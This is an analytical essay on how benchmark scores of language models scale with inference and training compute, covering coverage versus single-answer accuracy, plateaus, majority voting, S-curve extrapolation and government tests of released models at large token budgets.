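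Lucky guesses could also inflate coverage, because the answer key gives only the final answer. The team read 105 chains of thought that led to correct GSM8K answers and judged over 90% of them sound, so guessing seems to have been a minor problem there. Automatic checkers are also imperfect. About 11% of the SWE-bench Lite problems had tests that could return different results for the same solution. On CodeContests, 35 of 122 problems had tests that rejected some solutions listed as correct.

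A chart of coverage is therefore a good guide to usable accuracy in formal proof and a fair one in much of programming. Elsewhere it shows an upper limit, and usable accuracy may fall far below it.

### Is exponential cost a sign of brute force?

In the Forethought essay on log-x charts, Ord argues that exponentially rising cost is characteristic of brute force, which means trying the most basic approach over and over. He adds that computer scientists often take such costs as a sign that a problem is intractable, or at least that the approach is inadequate. He notes that the repeated-sampling curves look about as straight as o1's from roughly 20% to 80%.

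The slopes can be similar as well. According to the fit for Pythia-12B on MATH, going from 20% to 80% takes about 200 times as many attempts, compared with Ord's estimate of 100 times the compute for o1 on AIME. The models and benchmarks differ, so these figures don't show which method is more efficient, but they do show that simply repeating attempts can produce a curve like o1's.

Refined methods can also need exponentially growing amounts of compute, so Ord does not conclude that o1 is brute force. Alpha-beta pruning, a technique used in game-playing programs, is one example. Without it, a program that considers 30 moves at each turn does 30 times the work for every extra turn it looks ahead. At best, pruning reduces that factor to the square root of 30, about 5.5, so the program can look twice as far ahead with the same compute. If a similar improvement applied to a benchmark's thresholds,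 each would shrink to its square root. A task that needed 10,000 units would need 100, the four factors of ten would become two, and the slope would double from 25 points to 50.

Under the threshold account, needing exponentially more compute for steady gains is weaker evidence of brute force. A system that solved each task with a single chain of thought of the right length would still produce a straight line if those lengths were evenly spaced on a logarithmic scale. As Ord grants, the shape of the curve alone can't distinguish such a system from one that makes repeated independent attempts. A slope above about 85 points per tenfold increase in compute would rule out independent attempts, because they can't gain faster than that even at the steepest point of the curve when every problem is equally hard. O1's slope of 30 points is far below that limit.

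Ord guesses that o1 does better than brute force, since otherwise it would not have taken so long to develop, but this is weak evidence. OpenAI's own figures are somewhat stronger evidence, because voting raised the scores of o1 and o1-preview by only 5 to 7 points per tenfold increase in compute. However, voting does not check answers, and coverage (the share of problems with at least one correct answer) might have risen faster with the same answers. A fair test would plot the same model's scores from longer thinking and from repeated attempts with a checker on the same axis. Ord asks developers to publish such a brute-force curve, along with one for people.

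Another difficulty is that computer scientists measure how the computation needed grows with the size of a problem, not with the share of a test that a program passes. *Scaling of Capability and Efficiency at Inference Time in Large Reasoning Models* (2026) examines problem size in five reasoning models from the DeepSeek-R1-Distill family, with more than 4,000 problems for each. The probability of a correct solution fell exponentially as problems got larger. If repeated attempts were the only way to solve more problems, the number of attempts needed would therefore grow exponentially with size, and a benchmark with evenly spaced sizes would give a straight line on a log-x chart. But the length of the correct solutions grew much more slowly, roughly as a power of problem size. The length result covers only problems the models solved, so it may understate how much thinking the others would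 take. Still, it gives some reason to expect that longer thinking scales better than repetition.

Repeated attempts with a cheap model can also cost less than a single attempt with an expensive one. On SWE-bench Lite, Brown and colleagues solved 29.6% of the issues with five attempts per issue using DeepSeek's model, for a total of $10.80. With one attempt per issue, GPT-4o solved 24.0% for $39 and Claude 3.5 Sonnet solved 26.7% for $51. Exponential costs matter less when each attempt is cheap and the user stops after a few.

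### A percentage point is not a fixed amount of work

A benchmark counts a task that takes a person five minutes the same as one that takes a week. If the later points on a curve come from longer tasks, it isn't surprising that they take more compute. In *The Scaling Paradox*, his earlier Forethought essay, Ord acknowledges that practical effects may grow much faster than scores. Financial returns might even grow faster than the resources spent.

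Suppose that the thresholds of the 100 tasks are proportional to the time a person would need, and that compute costs a dollar for each hour of human work it replaces. The human times range from 1 to 10,000 minutes and are evenly spaced on a logarithmic scale.

| Human time per task | Tasks | Total human time | Cost of compute | Cost per percentage point | Cost per hour replaced |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
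| 1 to 10 minutes | 25 | 1.6 hours | $1.63 | $0.07 | $1 |
| 10 to 100 minutes | 25 | 16 hours | $16.30 | $0.65 | $1 |
| 100 to 1,000 minutes | 25 | 163 hours | $163 | $6.50 | $1 |
| 1,000 to 10,000 minutes | 25 | 1,629 hours | $1,629 | $65 | $1 |

The log-x chart shows a straight line. Each point costs ten times as much as in the row before, but the price of an hour's work stays the same. On these assumptions, the cost per point rises exponentially because the score counts tasks rather than hours.

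The table leaves out the cost of failed attempts. If the user caps spending at the equivalent of 1,000 minutes per task, the model completes 75 tasks, equal to 181 hours of human work, for $181. The 25 tasks it can't finish cost another $417, which raises the price to $3.30 per hour of human work replaced. A user who can tell in advance which tasks are too long avoids most of this extra cost.

Proportionality is an assumption. *When Reasoning Meets Its Laws* (2025) proposes that an efficient reasoning model should use compute in proportion to a problem's complexity, so that two unrelated questions asked together take as much compute as the two asked separately. The idea is plausible for long tasks made of separate parts, because a person's working time adds up in the same way. It is a hypothesis about how models should behave, but *The Art of Scaling Test-Time Compute for Large Language Models*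 (2025) found that existing models do tend to write more on harder problems. It also warns that a longer chain of thought does not guarantee a better answer.

The exponential fall in success with problem size suggests the opposite. If a model has an even chance of completing a task, and the same pattern holds, its chance on a task ten times as long is about 1 in 1,000. Succeeding at the longer task through repeated attempts would then take far more compute per hour of work. Measurement is needed to tell which account is closer to the truth, and later tests of released models compare tokens with human task time directly.

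### The spread of thresholds is an empirical matter

The theory does not require thresholds to be spread evenly over factors of ten. Schaeffer and colleagues suggest two reasons why a suitable spread might be common. Benchmark designers deliberately include a range of difficulties and avoid problems that are too easy or too hard. Researchers may also be more likely to write about results that form a neat pattern. Both reasons concern the choice of tests and results, so neither shows that ordinary work has the same spread.

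Success rates are most difficult to measure on the hardest problems. If a model fails 10,000 times in a row, its success rate is probably below about 0.0003, but it might still solve the problem within another 10,000 attempts, or it might never solve it. To handle this, Schaeffer and colleagues fit a smooth distribution to all the problems, including those not yet seen solved. On artificial data where the power law's exponent was known, this method estimated it with about a tenth of the usual error. For real problems, the forecast depends on whether the hardest ones follow the assumed distribution.

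Scores may not keep rising with the logarithm of compute. *Not All Error Yields to Scale* (2026) tracked models' performance on individual questions about images as compute increased, and classed 34% of the cases in one group as limited by a ceiling. At the highest quarter of compute levels, 85% of these cases still had an accuracy below 20%, and only 6.6% reached 50%. More compute might eventually help with some of them, but a straight line fitted to the easier questions would not reveal them.

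Extra compute can also lower the score. A model that reasons for longer sometimes carries an early mistake forward, so it may fail a problem it would have solved with less thinking. Such a problem has no single threshold of compute above which the model solves it.

Training also changes the spread of difficulty. *Learning Shrinks the Hard Tail* (2026) studies a simple mathematical model in which some inputs are far noisier, and so harder to predict, than others. In that model, the gain from repeated attempts depends on the amount of prior training. If this also holds for language models, a slope measured on one model may not apply to its successor, even on the same benchmark.

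## Controlled experiments on where the curves flatten

A curve may flatten on a log-x chart because the model has reached the limit of its ability. There are at least four other possible causes, and they call for different remedies.

| Cause of the flat curve | Evidence that points to it | What would raise the score |
|---|---|---|
| The benchmark is nearly solved, or the remaining items are faulty | Many different models level off at about the same high score | A harder or corrected benchmark |
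| The model can solve no more of the problems | Coverage stops rising too, even after many more attempts | A better model |
| The model produces the right answer, but nothing selects it | Coverage keeps rising while the accuracy of the chosen answers stays flat | A better way to check answers |
| The test set-up stops the model | Many responses run into a limit on length or turns | A looser limit |
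| Longer reasoning makes the answers worse | The same model scores lower on the same problems when it reasons for longer | Shorter reasoning, or different training |

The limit on length may be a token budget or the model's context window, which is the most text it can handle at once. A turn cap limits how many steps an agent can take.

To separate these causes, researchers must be able to change one thing at a time and inspect every response. Most of the experiments therefore use open models with at most a few tens of billions of weights, and mathematics problems with short answers that a program can check. The scores at which these models level off don't apply to large commercial models, but the causes probably do, since all five can affect a model of any size.

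### Benchmarks with little left to solve

*Compute-Accuracy Pareto Frontiers for Open-Source Reasoning Large Language Models* (Prucs, Csutora and colleagues, 2025) tested 19 open models on five benchmarks. Each model wrote one chain of thought per question, limited only by its context window. The team estimated the number of operations behind each answer from the model's design and plotted accuracy against that number on a logarithmic axis. The best scores level off below 10^16 operations per question on GSM8K and on MATH500, a set of 500 competition problems, but at much higher compute on AIME 2025 and GPQA Diamond.

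10^16 is a loose upper bound. By the team's formula, the small model Llama-3.1-8B could generate about 170,000 tokens with that much compute, far more than a grade-school word problem needs. The points on the chart also belong to different models, so the bend describes the best models in the sample and doesn't show what happens when one of them uses more reasoning tokens.

The exception is gpt-oss-20b, an open model from OpenAI, which the team ran at three effort settings.

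| Benchmark | Low effort | Medium effort | High effort |
|---|---|---|---|
| GSM8K | 92.2% | 93.4% | 92.9% |
| MATH500 | 89.6% | 95.6% | 95.4% |
| GPQA Diamond | 55.0% | 68.6% | 70.7% |
| AIME 2025 | 43.3% | 56.6% | 80.0% |

Going from medium to high effort added 23 points on AIME, 2 on GPQA Diamond and nothing on GSM8K or MATH500. The AIME gain is only seven problems out of 30, with one attempt at each, but it is large enough to show that extra thinking could still help this model. GSM8K is nearly solved, with 12 of the 19 model configurations scoring between 91% and 96%, including one with only 4 billion weights. Some of the remaining errors may come from the GSM8K answer key, which contains the wrong answer mentioned earlier.

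### Problems beyond a model's reach

For the harder benchmarks, Prucs and colleagues conclude that more compute can't help once a problem exceeds a model's basic ability. One attempt per question is weak evidence for this, because a model that fails once might succeed on its hundredth try.

*Scaling of Capability and Efficiency at Inference Time in Large Reasoning Models* better measures how hard a problem a model can solve, because the team controlled the difficulty. The five models had to add a list of numbers, check whether brackets matched, decide whether a string contained an odd or even number of ones, and look up an item in a list. Each task had 100 random problems at each of a dozen sizes, from 2 items to 500.

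On addition, the smallest model's success rate fell by a factor of about 2.7 each time the list grew by 26 numbers. For the largest model, the same drop took 364 more numbers. If the decline started at 100% and continued towards zero, the smallest model would add 100 numbers correctly about 2% of the time and the largest about 76% of the time.

Across models from 1.5 billion to 70 billion weights, doubling the number of weights made the longest manageable list about 1.6 times as long, so a list twice as long takes about 2.7 times as many weights. The larger models' correct solutions were not systematically shorter. Since each token from a larger model takes more arithmetic, a larger model can solve harder problems but doesn't solve the easy ones with less compute.

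An exponential decline never reaches zero. On the same assumptions, the smallest model would add 200 numbers correctly about once in 2,000 attempts. In 80 attempts it would have only a 4% chance of succeeding even once, so its coverage would look flat and close to zero. In 10,000 attempts it would almost certainly succeed at least once. A flat coverage curve is therefore evidence of a limit only within the range of attempts tested.

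Some of the measured decline also comes from responses that didn't finish. The team stopped each response at 75,000 tokens and counted an unfinished chain of thought as wrong. On the bracket task, random guessing would be right half the time, but the smaller models' scores fell towards zero on long strings because they often gave no answer.

### Correct answers that nothing selects

Outsiders began testing OpenAI's o1 panels soon after their release. In 2024, Hugh Zhang reconstructed the test-time panel with o1-mini, a smaller model from the same family, and found that majority voting stopped helping at about 131,000 (2^17) tokens.

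Accuracy from voting has to level off eventually, because with enough votes the winner on each problem is the model's most common answer, and further votes don't change it. Suppose a model gives the right answer to a problem 30% of the time and one particular wrong answer 40% of the time. Ten attempts have a 97% chance of including the right answer, but a vote among a thousand attempts will almost certainly choose the wrong one. Zhang's plateau therefore doesn't show that o1-mini was unable to solve any more problems.

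*Test-Time Scaling in Reasoning LLMs* (Hariri, Chen and colleagues, 2026) measured the gap between pass@1 and coverage on a large scale and released 1.4 million of the collected attempts. In one experiment, 20 configurations of open models answered each of 120 competition mathematics problems 80 times. The median configuration had a pass@1 of 56% and a coverage of 82% with 80 attempts.

The results for the strongest model, Qwen3-30B-A3B-Thinking, show two of the causes. It answered about 91 of the 120 problems correctly in a typical single attempt, and voting over 80 attempts raised that only to 94. At least one of the 80 attempts was correct for 110 problems. The other ten might therefore be beyond the model's ability, while for 16 problems the model found the correct answer but the vote chose a wrong one.

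Another selection rule chose the response with the highest average probability per token, a rough measure of the model's confidence. Accuracy fell from 75.6% with one response to 65.8% with 80. A larger pool is more likely to contain a wrong answer with a very high average probability, which the rule will then select. On a log-x chart, the model would appear to get worse with more compute, although it hadn't changed and its coverage had risen by 16 points.

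In a second experiment, Hariri and colleagues used 186 newer competition problems and had another model, Qwen3.6-35B-A3B, rate every response without seeing the answer key. The system then submitted the response with the highest rating.

| Model that wrote the 80 responses | Problems with at least one correct response | Problems where the rater chose a correct response | Gap in points |
|---|---|---|---|
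| gpt-oss-20b, low effort | 72.6% | 58.1% | 14.5 |
| gpt-oss-20b, medium effort | 91.9% | 75.8% | 16.1 |
| gpt-oss-20b, high effort | 93.5% | 81.7% | 11.8 |
| Qwen3.6-35B-A3B | 94.6% | 86.6% | 8.1 |

Going from medium to high effort raised coverage by less than 2 points but raised the accuracy of the chosen answers by 6. At this stage, longer thinking helped mainly with problems that the model could already solve occasionally, so measuring coverage alone would have shown little benefit.

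The rater was less reliable on its own responses, which matters for systems in which one model both answers and checks. It rated a random correct response above a random wrong one 88% of the time when gpt-oss-20b had written them, but only 74% of the time when it had written them itself. The chart's horizontal axis counts only the responses and omits the compute the rater used to read them, so each point would be further right if that compute were included.

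The same team found a much wider gap outside mathematics. On 3,600 graduate-level questions from the SuperGPQA benchmark, gpt-oss-20b at high effort averaged 45%, but its coverage with 80 attempts was 82%. Lucky guesses probably account for part of this gap, because the questions are multiple-choice and the model had 80 attempts at each. But 650 questions had no correct response. Guessing can't explain those failures, which may come from faulty questions or a real limit on the model's knowledge.

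### Limits in the test set-up

The experiment with 186 problems capped responses at 81,920 tokens. None of gpt-oss-20b's responses reached this limit at low effort, but 2,399 of 14,880 (16%) did at high effort. A response that hits the limit before the model has settled on an answer is unlikely to be marked correct. Some of the flattening at high effort may therefore come from the limit, but a chart of scores against effort would not show this.

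*s1* (Muennighoff, Yang and colleagues, 2025), an early open attempt to reproduce OpenAI's test-time curve, ran into several such limits. The team trained an open model with 32 billion weights on only 1,000 worked solutions, which took 26 minutes on 16 chips. They then controlled how long the model thought with a method they call budget forcing. To shorten the thinking, they inserted the marker that ends it, and the model had to give its best answer so far. To lengthen it, they removed that marker whenever the model tried to stop and added the word "Wait", after which the model often rechecked its work.

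On AIME 2024, the model scored 50% without intervention and 53% when the team made it continue reasoning twice. With six forced continuations, it scored 57% using about 7,300 tokens on average, and the curve levelled off. Further continuations tended to send the model into repetitive loops, so the plateau shows the limit of this way of prolonging reasoning. A model trained by reinforcement learning to reason at length might have used the extra tokens better, and the team suggests testing that.

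The top of the curve is also hard to read because the exam has only 30 problems. The rise from 50% to 57% is a difference of only two problems. When the same team compared two versions of their model on this exam, the 3-point difference had a 95% confidence interval from −13 to +20 points. A test of this size can reveal a large rise, such as the one from very short thinking to several thousand tokens, but can't show exactly where the rise ends.

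In another test, the team prompted the model to use up to 512 reasoning steps. On 12 of the 30 problems, the response outgrew the context window, and the score dropped sharply. Making several shorter attempts avoids this limit. A search that ran sixteen attempts at a time and used a reward model to rate partial solutions did better than voting or one long chain. But here too, the horizontal axis left out the reward model's compute.

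Less obvious settings can also change the height of a plateau. Prucs and colleagues compared their results with the scores developers had reported for the same models. On AIME 2025, gpt-oss-20b at high effort scored 80% in their tests and 92% in OpenAI's report. A small DeepSeek model scored 50% against a reported 76%. The team attributes such differences to sampling settings, prompt format, and the use of majority votes in official figures. Chance must also play a part, since the test has only 30 problems. Gaps of 12 and 26 points are larger than many of the gains in these charts, so a ceiling measured in one set-up may not hold in another.

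Agents can hit turn caps in the same way. The UK's AI Security Institute has varied the token budget directly in its tests of released models.

### Accuracy that falls with longer reasoning

Prucs and colleagues found that wrong answers tended to be longer than right ones in nearly all of their models. This doesn't by itself show that long reasoning causes errors, because hard problems lead to both longer reasoning and more mistakes.

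One of the s1 experiments removes the difference in difficulty, but mistakes may affect how long the responses are. Muennighoff and colleagues sampled responses to every AIME problem until all of them were shorter than a chosen limit, then repeated this with limits from 3,500 to 16,000 tokens. The best score was 40%, and accuracy tended to fall as the limit rose. They suggest that a response stays short when the model happens to start on the right track, and grows long when it makes a mistake and has to backtrack.

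The horizontal axis of that chart also leaves out most of the compute, because it shows only the average length of the responses that the team kept. Getting a response under the tightest limit took an average of 655 tries, while the first try was enough under the loosest limit. If the axis showed all the tokens generated, the curve would rise with compute.

Better evidence comes from making the same model think for longer. When the s1 team made their model continue twice without adding any text, its score fell from 93.0% to 90.2% on MATH500 and from 57.6% to 55.1% on GPQA Diamond. When they added "Wait" each time, its score stayed at 93.0% on MATH500 and rose to 59.6% on GPQA Diamond. The differences are a few points, but they suggest that extra thinking can help or hurt depending on what prompts it.

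*Inverse Scaling in Test-Time Compute* (2025) examines such declines systematically. As their reasoning grew longer, the models remained accurate on standard arithmetic benchmarks and declined little on tasks from the Inverse Scaling Prize, a collection on which larger models do worse than smaller ones. The researchers therefore built five main tasks to find the conditions under which longer reasoning does harm, and added 15 tasks relevant to safety. Accuracy fell with longer reasoning under some conditions that existing benchmarks don't capture.

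The study counted a decline only if accuracy fell by more than 2% and the confidence intervals did not overlap. For tasks scored by numerical prediction error, the threshold was 0.05. These criteria exclude most accidental dips, but a decline just above the threshold would be small next to the rises of 20 to 60 points on the developers' charts. Because the researchers designed the main tasks to provoke the effect, their results show that it exists but not how often it occurs in ordinary use.

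Training can remove at least some of these declines. *Incentivizing Consistent, Effective and Scalable Reasoning Capability in Audio LLMs* (2025) tested models that answer questions about sound recordings. As reasoning grew longer, accuracy collapsed in a model without special training and fluctuated with no clear benefit in one trained with standard reinforcement learning. When the researchers rewarded the quality of the reasoning process as well as the final answer, accuracy climbed with length to a peak of 76.5%. When they also penalised overthinking, it peaked at 77.1% with chains of only about 35 to 40 tokens. That is very short by the standards of mathematical reasoning, and longer chains would have wasted compute on this task even with the improved model.

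### Fitting an S-curve to training compute

Khatri and colleagues ran the largest controlled study of the training axis, using more than 400,000 GPU-hours. Most of their runs trained a model with 8 billion weights on mathematics problems. The S-curve introduced earlier lets them tell whether a change in method raises the ceiling (A) or only helps a run reach it sooner (B and Cmid).

To fit the curve, the team keeps 1,000 problems out of training. Every 100 training steps, the model attempts each of them 16 times, and the average success rate becomes one point on the curve. The team usually discards the points from the first 1,500 GPU-hours or so because they make the fit less stable. They then fit the curve to the early part of a run, extend it, and let training continue to test the prediction.

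| Run | Fitted on data up to | Predicted up to |
|---|---|---|
| Variants of the 8-billion-weight model | 8,000 GPU-hours | 16,000 GPU-hours |
| Longest run of the same model | 50,000 GPU-hours | 100,000 GPU-hours |
| Llama-4 Scout, a larger model | 16,000 GPU-hours | 45,000 GPU-hours |

In each case, the later points closely followed the predicted curve. The team also trained the same model three times with the same method and found that the fitted ceiling varied by about 2 points in either direction. The 9-point gain from higher numerical precision is much larger than that variation.

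However, the precision setting alone did not produce that gain. In the team's final method, which combines many improvements, returning to the lower precision made little difference to the 8-billion-weight model. Most other single changes also left the ceiling about the same and mainly affected efficiency. For example, replacing the final method's loss function (the formula that turns scored attempts into changes to the weights) with an older one lowered B from 2.01 to 1.77. The ceiling therefore depends on the whole training set-up, and a change that raises it in one set-up may have no effect in another.

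Some of these training ceilings have the same causes as the plateaus in test-time compute. The standard runs allowed the model about 12,000 tokens of thinking. When the team raised the maximum response length from about 14,000 tokens to 32,000, training was slower at first but the fitted ceiling was higher, so part of the old ceiling came from the length limit. Llama-4 Scout, a larger model, had a much higher ceiling and surpassed the smaller model's performance with a sixth of the reinforcement-learning compute, so a plateau in a small model does not show that reinforcement learning has stopped working.

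Where the curve flattens also depends on the test. With small batches, scores on outside benchmarks stopped improving early, while the score on held-out training problems was still rising. The S-curve predicted scores well on problems of the same kind as those in the training set, but the team made no comparable study of its predictions on unfamiliar tests. They do report a consistent upward trend on AIME 2024 in the longest runs.

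### Why a straight line overshoots

On a logarithmic axis, an S-curve is steepest at its halfway point. Anyone who extrapolates from a straight line fitted around that point is assuming that the curve will stay that steep.

Suppose a training run starts at 20%, has a ceiling of 60%, and reaches its halfway point at 1,000 GPU-hours, with B equal to 1. Its score is then

score = 20 + 40 / (1 + 1,000/C)

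An analyst who tests the model at 500, 1,000 and 2,000 GPU-hours finds scores of 33.3%, 40.0% and 46.7%. The score rises 6.7 percentage points with each doubling of compute, which forms a straight line on a logarithmic compute axis, so the analyst sees no sign of a ceiling in these data.

| GPU-hours | True score | Score predicted by the line | Error in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2,000 (last point in the fit) | 46.7% | 46.7% | 0 |
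| 4,000 | 52.0% | 53.3% | 1.3 |
| 8,000 | 55.6% | 60.0% | 4.4 |
| 16,000 | 57.6% | 66.7% | 9.0 |
| 32,000 | 58.8% | 73.3% | 14.5 |

At twice the compute of the last fitted point, the line is only 1.3 points too high, less than the variation between the three identical runs in the study by Khatri and colleagues. At 8,000 GPU-hours the line has reached the ceiling, and beyond that it predicts scores this run can never achieve.

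A steeper S-curve bends sooner. If B is 2, about the value for the final method in that study, the three fitted points are 28%, 40% and 52%. They again lie on a perfect line, but extending that line to 4,000 GPU-hours gives 64%, while the true score is 57.6%. A steep early climb can therefore make a straight-line forecast less reliable, even though it looks more encouraging.

Both shapes fitted the runs by Cheng and colleagues about equally well. Predictions were reliable up to about twice the fitted compute in mathematics and for the average over all tasks, but less so in coding and planning, where training was noisier. Cheng and colleagues argue that the plateau usually appears only late in training, beyond the point most groups with limited compute can reach. Such groups can reasonably use the straight line for short-range forecasts, but not to estimate the ceiling.

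Both studies checked their forecasts at no more than about three times the compute used for the fit, but on OpenAI's training chart the final o3 used ten times the compute of o1. In the worked example with B equal to 1, a forecast at ten times the compute of the last fitted point would be 69%, while the true score would be 58%.

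## Released models tested at large compute budgets

The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body, has tested commercial models rather than small open ones, allowing up to 100 million tokens per attempt. Some performance curves were still rising at the largest budget, while others had been flat for most of the range.

AISI first saw continued gains in cybersecurity. *Evidence for inference scaling in AI cyber tasks* (2026), which AISI wrote with the security company Irregular, reports that each doubling of the token budget raised the success rate by about the same number of points, which is a straight line on a log-x chart. Models solved about 8% of AISI's tasks only after the budget rose from 10 million to 50 million tokens. That is about 11 points per tenfold increase, if a task counts as solved after one success. AISI and Irregular tested only cyber tasks and did not know whether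 the pattern would hold in other domains.

### One set-up for seven benchmarks

McFadyen, Jorgensen and colleagues (2026), in *How Inference Compute Shapes Frontier LLM Evaluation*, studied the same question in other fields. Their main experiment tested six models on five benchmarks. The models were three Claude Opus and three GPT-5 releases from May 2025 to March 2026. They added AISI's earlier data from two cyber tests, bringing the total to 12 models. Each model made five attempts at every task under each set of rules.

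The experiments used the same simple methods throughout. Besides having a larger budget, each model could summarise its earlier work whenever the conversation passed 130,000 tokens and continue from the summary, so its context window no longer limited the length of an attempt. In the main experiment, it could also submit up to 999 answers per attempt. To prevent endless loops, a second model ended the attempt when three or more successive answers were equivalent.

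The budgets count both the tokens a model reads and the tokens it writes. An agent typically rereads its history at each step, so a large part of a 10-million-token attempt is probably repeated input. These totals are therefore not comparable with the thinking tokens on the charts for o1 or gpt-oss. Each model call allowed at most 16,000 tokens of reasoning.

### Where each curve flattens

McFadyen and colleagues compared their budgets with those that other evaluators usually publish. The table below shows the average gain across models from the usual budget (the upper end, where there is a range) to the largest one tested. The slope is that gain divided by the number of tenfold steps between the two budgets.

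| Benchmark | Usual budget, tokens | Largest budget, tokens | Gain in points | Points per tenfold increase | Curves still rising at the largest budget |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| FrontierMath (advanced mathematics) | 1 million | 10 million | 11.7 | 11.7 | Mostly the newer models |
| Humanity's Last Exam (expert questions) | 64,000 | 5 million | 9.3 | 4.9 | Some Opus models |
| TerminalBench (command-line work) | 0.9 to 7.3 million | 10 million | 1.3 | 9.2 | All six models |
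| SWE-Bench Pro (software engineering) | 0.5 to 16 million | 30 million | 0.3 | 1.0 | GPT-5 and GPT-5.2; Opus 4.5 and 4.6 under one set of rules each |
| HealthBench (medical conversations) | 16,000 | 10 million | 0.3 | 0.1 | None |
| Cyber CTFs (71 short hacking tasks) | – | 50 million | – | – | All ten models |
| The Last Ones (one simulated network attack) | – | 100 million | – | – | Three of five models |

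TerminalBench scores rose nearly as steeply per doubling of tokens as FrontierMath scores, although McFadyen and colleagues group TerminalBench with SWE-Bench Pro as a benchmark where more tokens add little beyond the usual range. The raw gain of 1.3 points looks small because the step from 7.3 to 10 million tokens is less than half a doubling. The estimate is rough, since the margin on the gain is ±1.0 points, but it agrees with the finding that all six models were still improving at the cap.

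The averages for FrontierMath and Humanity's Last Exam have margins of ±11 and ±12 points, about as large as the gains themselves, so a typical gain says little about any one model. On FrontierMath, the two oldest models, Opus 4 and GPT-5, flattened earlier than most of the later ones. On Humanity's Last Exam the split ran between developers. Without feedback on their answers, all three GPT models flattened before 64,000 tokens, while the Opus models flattened later or not at all. (The published limit of 64,000 counts only output, so an ordinary test would reach slightly further along the curve than the table assumes.)

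The study counts a curve as flat only if its slope over the last doubling of the budget is below 1 point per tenfold increase, a gain of less than 0.3 points from that doubling. FrontierMath has only 12 tasks here, with 60 attempts under each set of rules, so one success in the second half of the budget adds 1.7 points and is enough to classify the curve as still rising. On TerminalBench, two late successes among 410 attempts are enough. The "still rising" label can therefore depend on a few attempts, and the slope at the cap is more informative.

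In The Last Ones, a model must steal data from a simulated company network in 32 steps. The oldest model tested, Claude Sonnet 4.5, and the newest, Claude Mythos Preview, both stopped improving as the compute budget grew. Sonnet 4.5 leveled off at the low end of the S-curve, apparently because it reached steps it could not do at any budget. Mythos Preview leveled off near the top, after completing most of the steps.

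### The early plateau on HealthBench

HealthBench differs most from the cyber tests. All six models' scores leveled off within the usual 16,000 tokens, and a budget 625 times as large added a third of a point.

However, the models hardly used that budget on HealthBench, where at least 99.5% of attempts ended because the model kept giving equivalent answers. The long flat stretch therefore reflects models that had stopped producing new answers, and the test did not measure what millions of tokens of fresh work would have achieved. On TerminalBench, by contrast, 34% of the attempts without feedback used the whole budget.

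McFadyen and colleagues suggest that the models may have lacked the medical knowledge, that the model grading the answers may have been unable to recognise better ones, or that the set-up may have been a poor fit for the task. AISI's *More compute, more capability*, a summary from July 2026, attributes the general pattern to whether agents can check their work. Extra compute helps most where an agent can run its code or try its exploit and see what happens. A model that gives medical advice in a test without tools gets no such feedback. This explanation fits the ordering of the benchmarks fairly well, although seven benchmarks are too few to test it.

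### Are the headline gains relative or in points?

According to the July summary, raising the budget from 1 million to 10 million tokens improved performance by about 25% on the two software benchmarks and by about 22% on mathematics and academic questions (up to 5 million tokens for Humanity's Last Exam). AISI does not specify whether these are relative gains or percentage points.

The 22% must be a relative gain, because scores on FrontierMath and Humanity's Last Exam rose by much less than 22 points. The FrontierMath average rose 11.7 points over that range to 62.5%, so it started near 51% and the relative gain is 23%. Scores on Humanity's Last Exam rose only 9.3 points, even with a starting budget of 64,000 tokens.

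The 25% is probably relative too, since it appears in the same sentence, but the paper has no table of scores at 1 million tokens to confirm this. Scores on the two software benchmarks ended at about 66% on average, so a relative gain of 25% would mean a rise from about 53%, or 13 points for ten times the tokens. Reading the figure as 25 points would make the slope seem almost twice as steep.

### Many submissions and a single answer

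In these tests, an attempt earned credit if any of its submissions was correct. Under one set of rules, the model was told after each submission whether it was right, and the attempt ended at the first correct answer. Under the other, the model was told only that its answer had been saved, and a correct answer still counted if the model later replaced it with a wrong one. Scores under both sets of rules are therefore closer to coverage than to pass@1, which reflects the single answer an ordinary user gets from asking once.

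The final score minus the average gain from repeated submission is roughly the score on the first submission, which is closer to what a user would see.

| Benchmark | First submission | Further gain without feedback | Further gain with feedback |
|---|---|---|---|
| Humanity's Last Exam | 25% | 9.1 points | 25.1 points |
| SWE-Bench Pro | 53% | 12.7 | 16.0 |
| TerminalBench | 55% | 8.4 | 12.4 |
| FrontierMath | 56% | 5.3 | 7.5 |
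| HealthBench | 36% | 12.7 | 15.7 |

(For HealthBench, which awards partial marks, a success here means a score above the median of 0.38.)

Feedback matters more on Humanity's Last Exam than on any other benchmark. With feedback, the models kept making useful guesses for about 13 submissions and doubled their first score. McFadyen and colleagues had removed the multiple-choice questions, so the models could not work through the options. Like coverage, the score with feedback is realistic where something can check the answers, such as a test suite in programming, but on this benchmark it is a poor guide to ordinary use. SWE-Bench Pro was the only other benchmark where feedback made a statistically clear difference to eventual success.

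The rules also let an attempt keep any credit it has earned, so the score can never fall as the budget grows. If longer work led a model to abandon correct answers, these charts would not show it.

### One long attempt or ten short ones

McFadyen and colleagues used the same data to compare sustained work with repeated attempts at equal compute, which is close to the comparison Ord asked developers to publish. They gave a fixed total budget either to one attempt or to ten independent attempts that split it, and counted the task as solved if any attempt succeeded.

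On the three benchmarks where models work with tools over many steps, one long attempt scored higher than ten short ones until the token budget was close to the cap. The ten short attempts overtook it at about 5 to 10 million tokens on TerminalBench, 9 to 10 million on FrontierMath and 23 to 30 million on SWE-Bench Pro. At the cap, splitting the budget added 3 points on FrontierMath and SWE-Bench Pro and 6 on TerminalBench. Opus 4.6, GPT-5.2 and GPT-5.4, which are among the newest models, still scored higher on FrontierMath with one long attempt. This is reasonable evidence that recent models do something more useful with a long budget than start over repeatedly, although a long attempt can itself contain several submissions.

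Splitting helped much more on Humanity's Last Exam, by 19 points, and on HealthBench, by 28, though some of the HealthBench gain may be grading noise. When the team had stronger models regrade a sample, the original grader's errors had a standard deviation of 0.24 on a scale where most scores lie between 0 and 1. McFadyen and colleagues argue that these errors cancel because they fall equally in both directions. They do cancel in an average, but the highest-scoring of ten attempts is often one the grader overrated. Humanity's Last Exam doesn't have this problem, since its grader wrongly accepted only 1 of 2,186 incorrect answers.

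### Tokens and human working time

AISI explains the smooth rise of benchmark curves much as the threshold account does, and adds that tasks with higher thresholds also take people longer. It plotted the fewest tokens any model had used to solve each task against the time a skilled person would need, for 211 software tasks from METR and 78 of its own cyber tasks. Tokens rise with time as a power law with an exponent of about 0.7 to 1.0, so a task that takes a person ten times as long takes a model about five to ten times the tokens.

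An exponent of 1 would match the proportionality assumed in the earlier worked example. A lower exponent means that long tasks use less compute per hour of human work than short ones. On this evidence, later points on a log-x chart use more compute largely because they represent more work.

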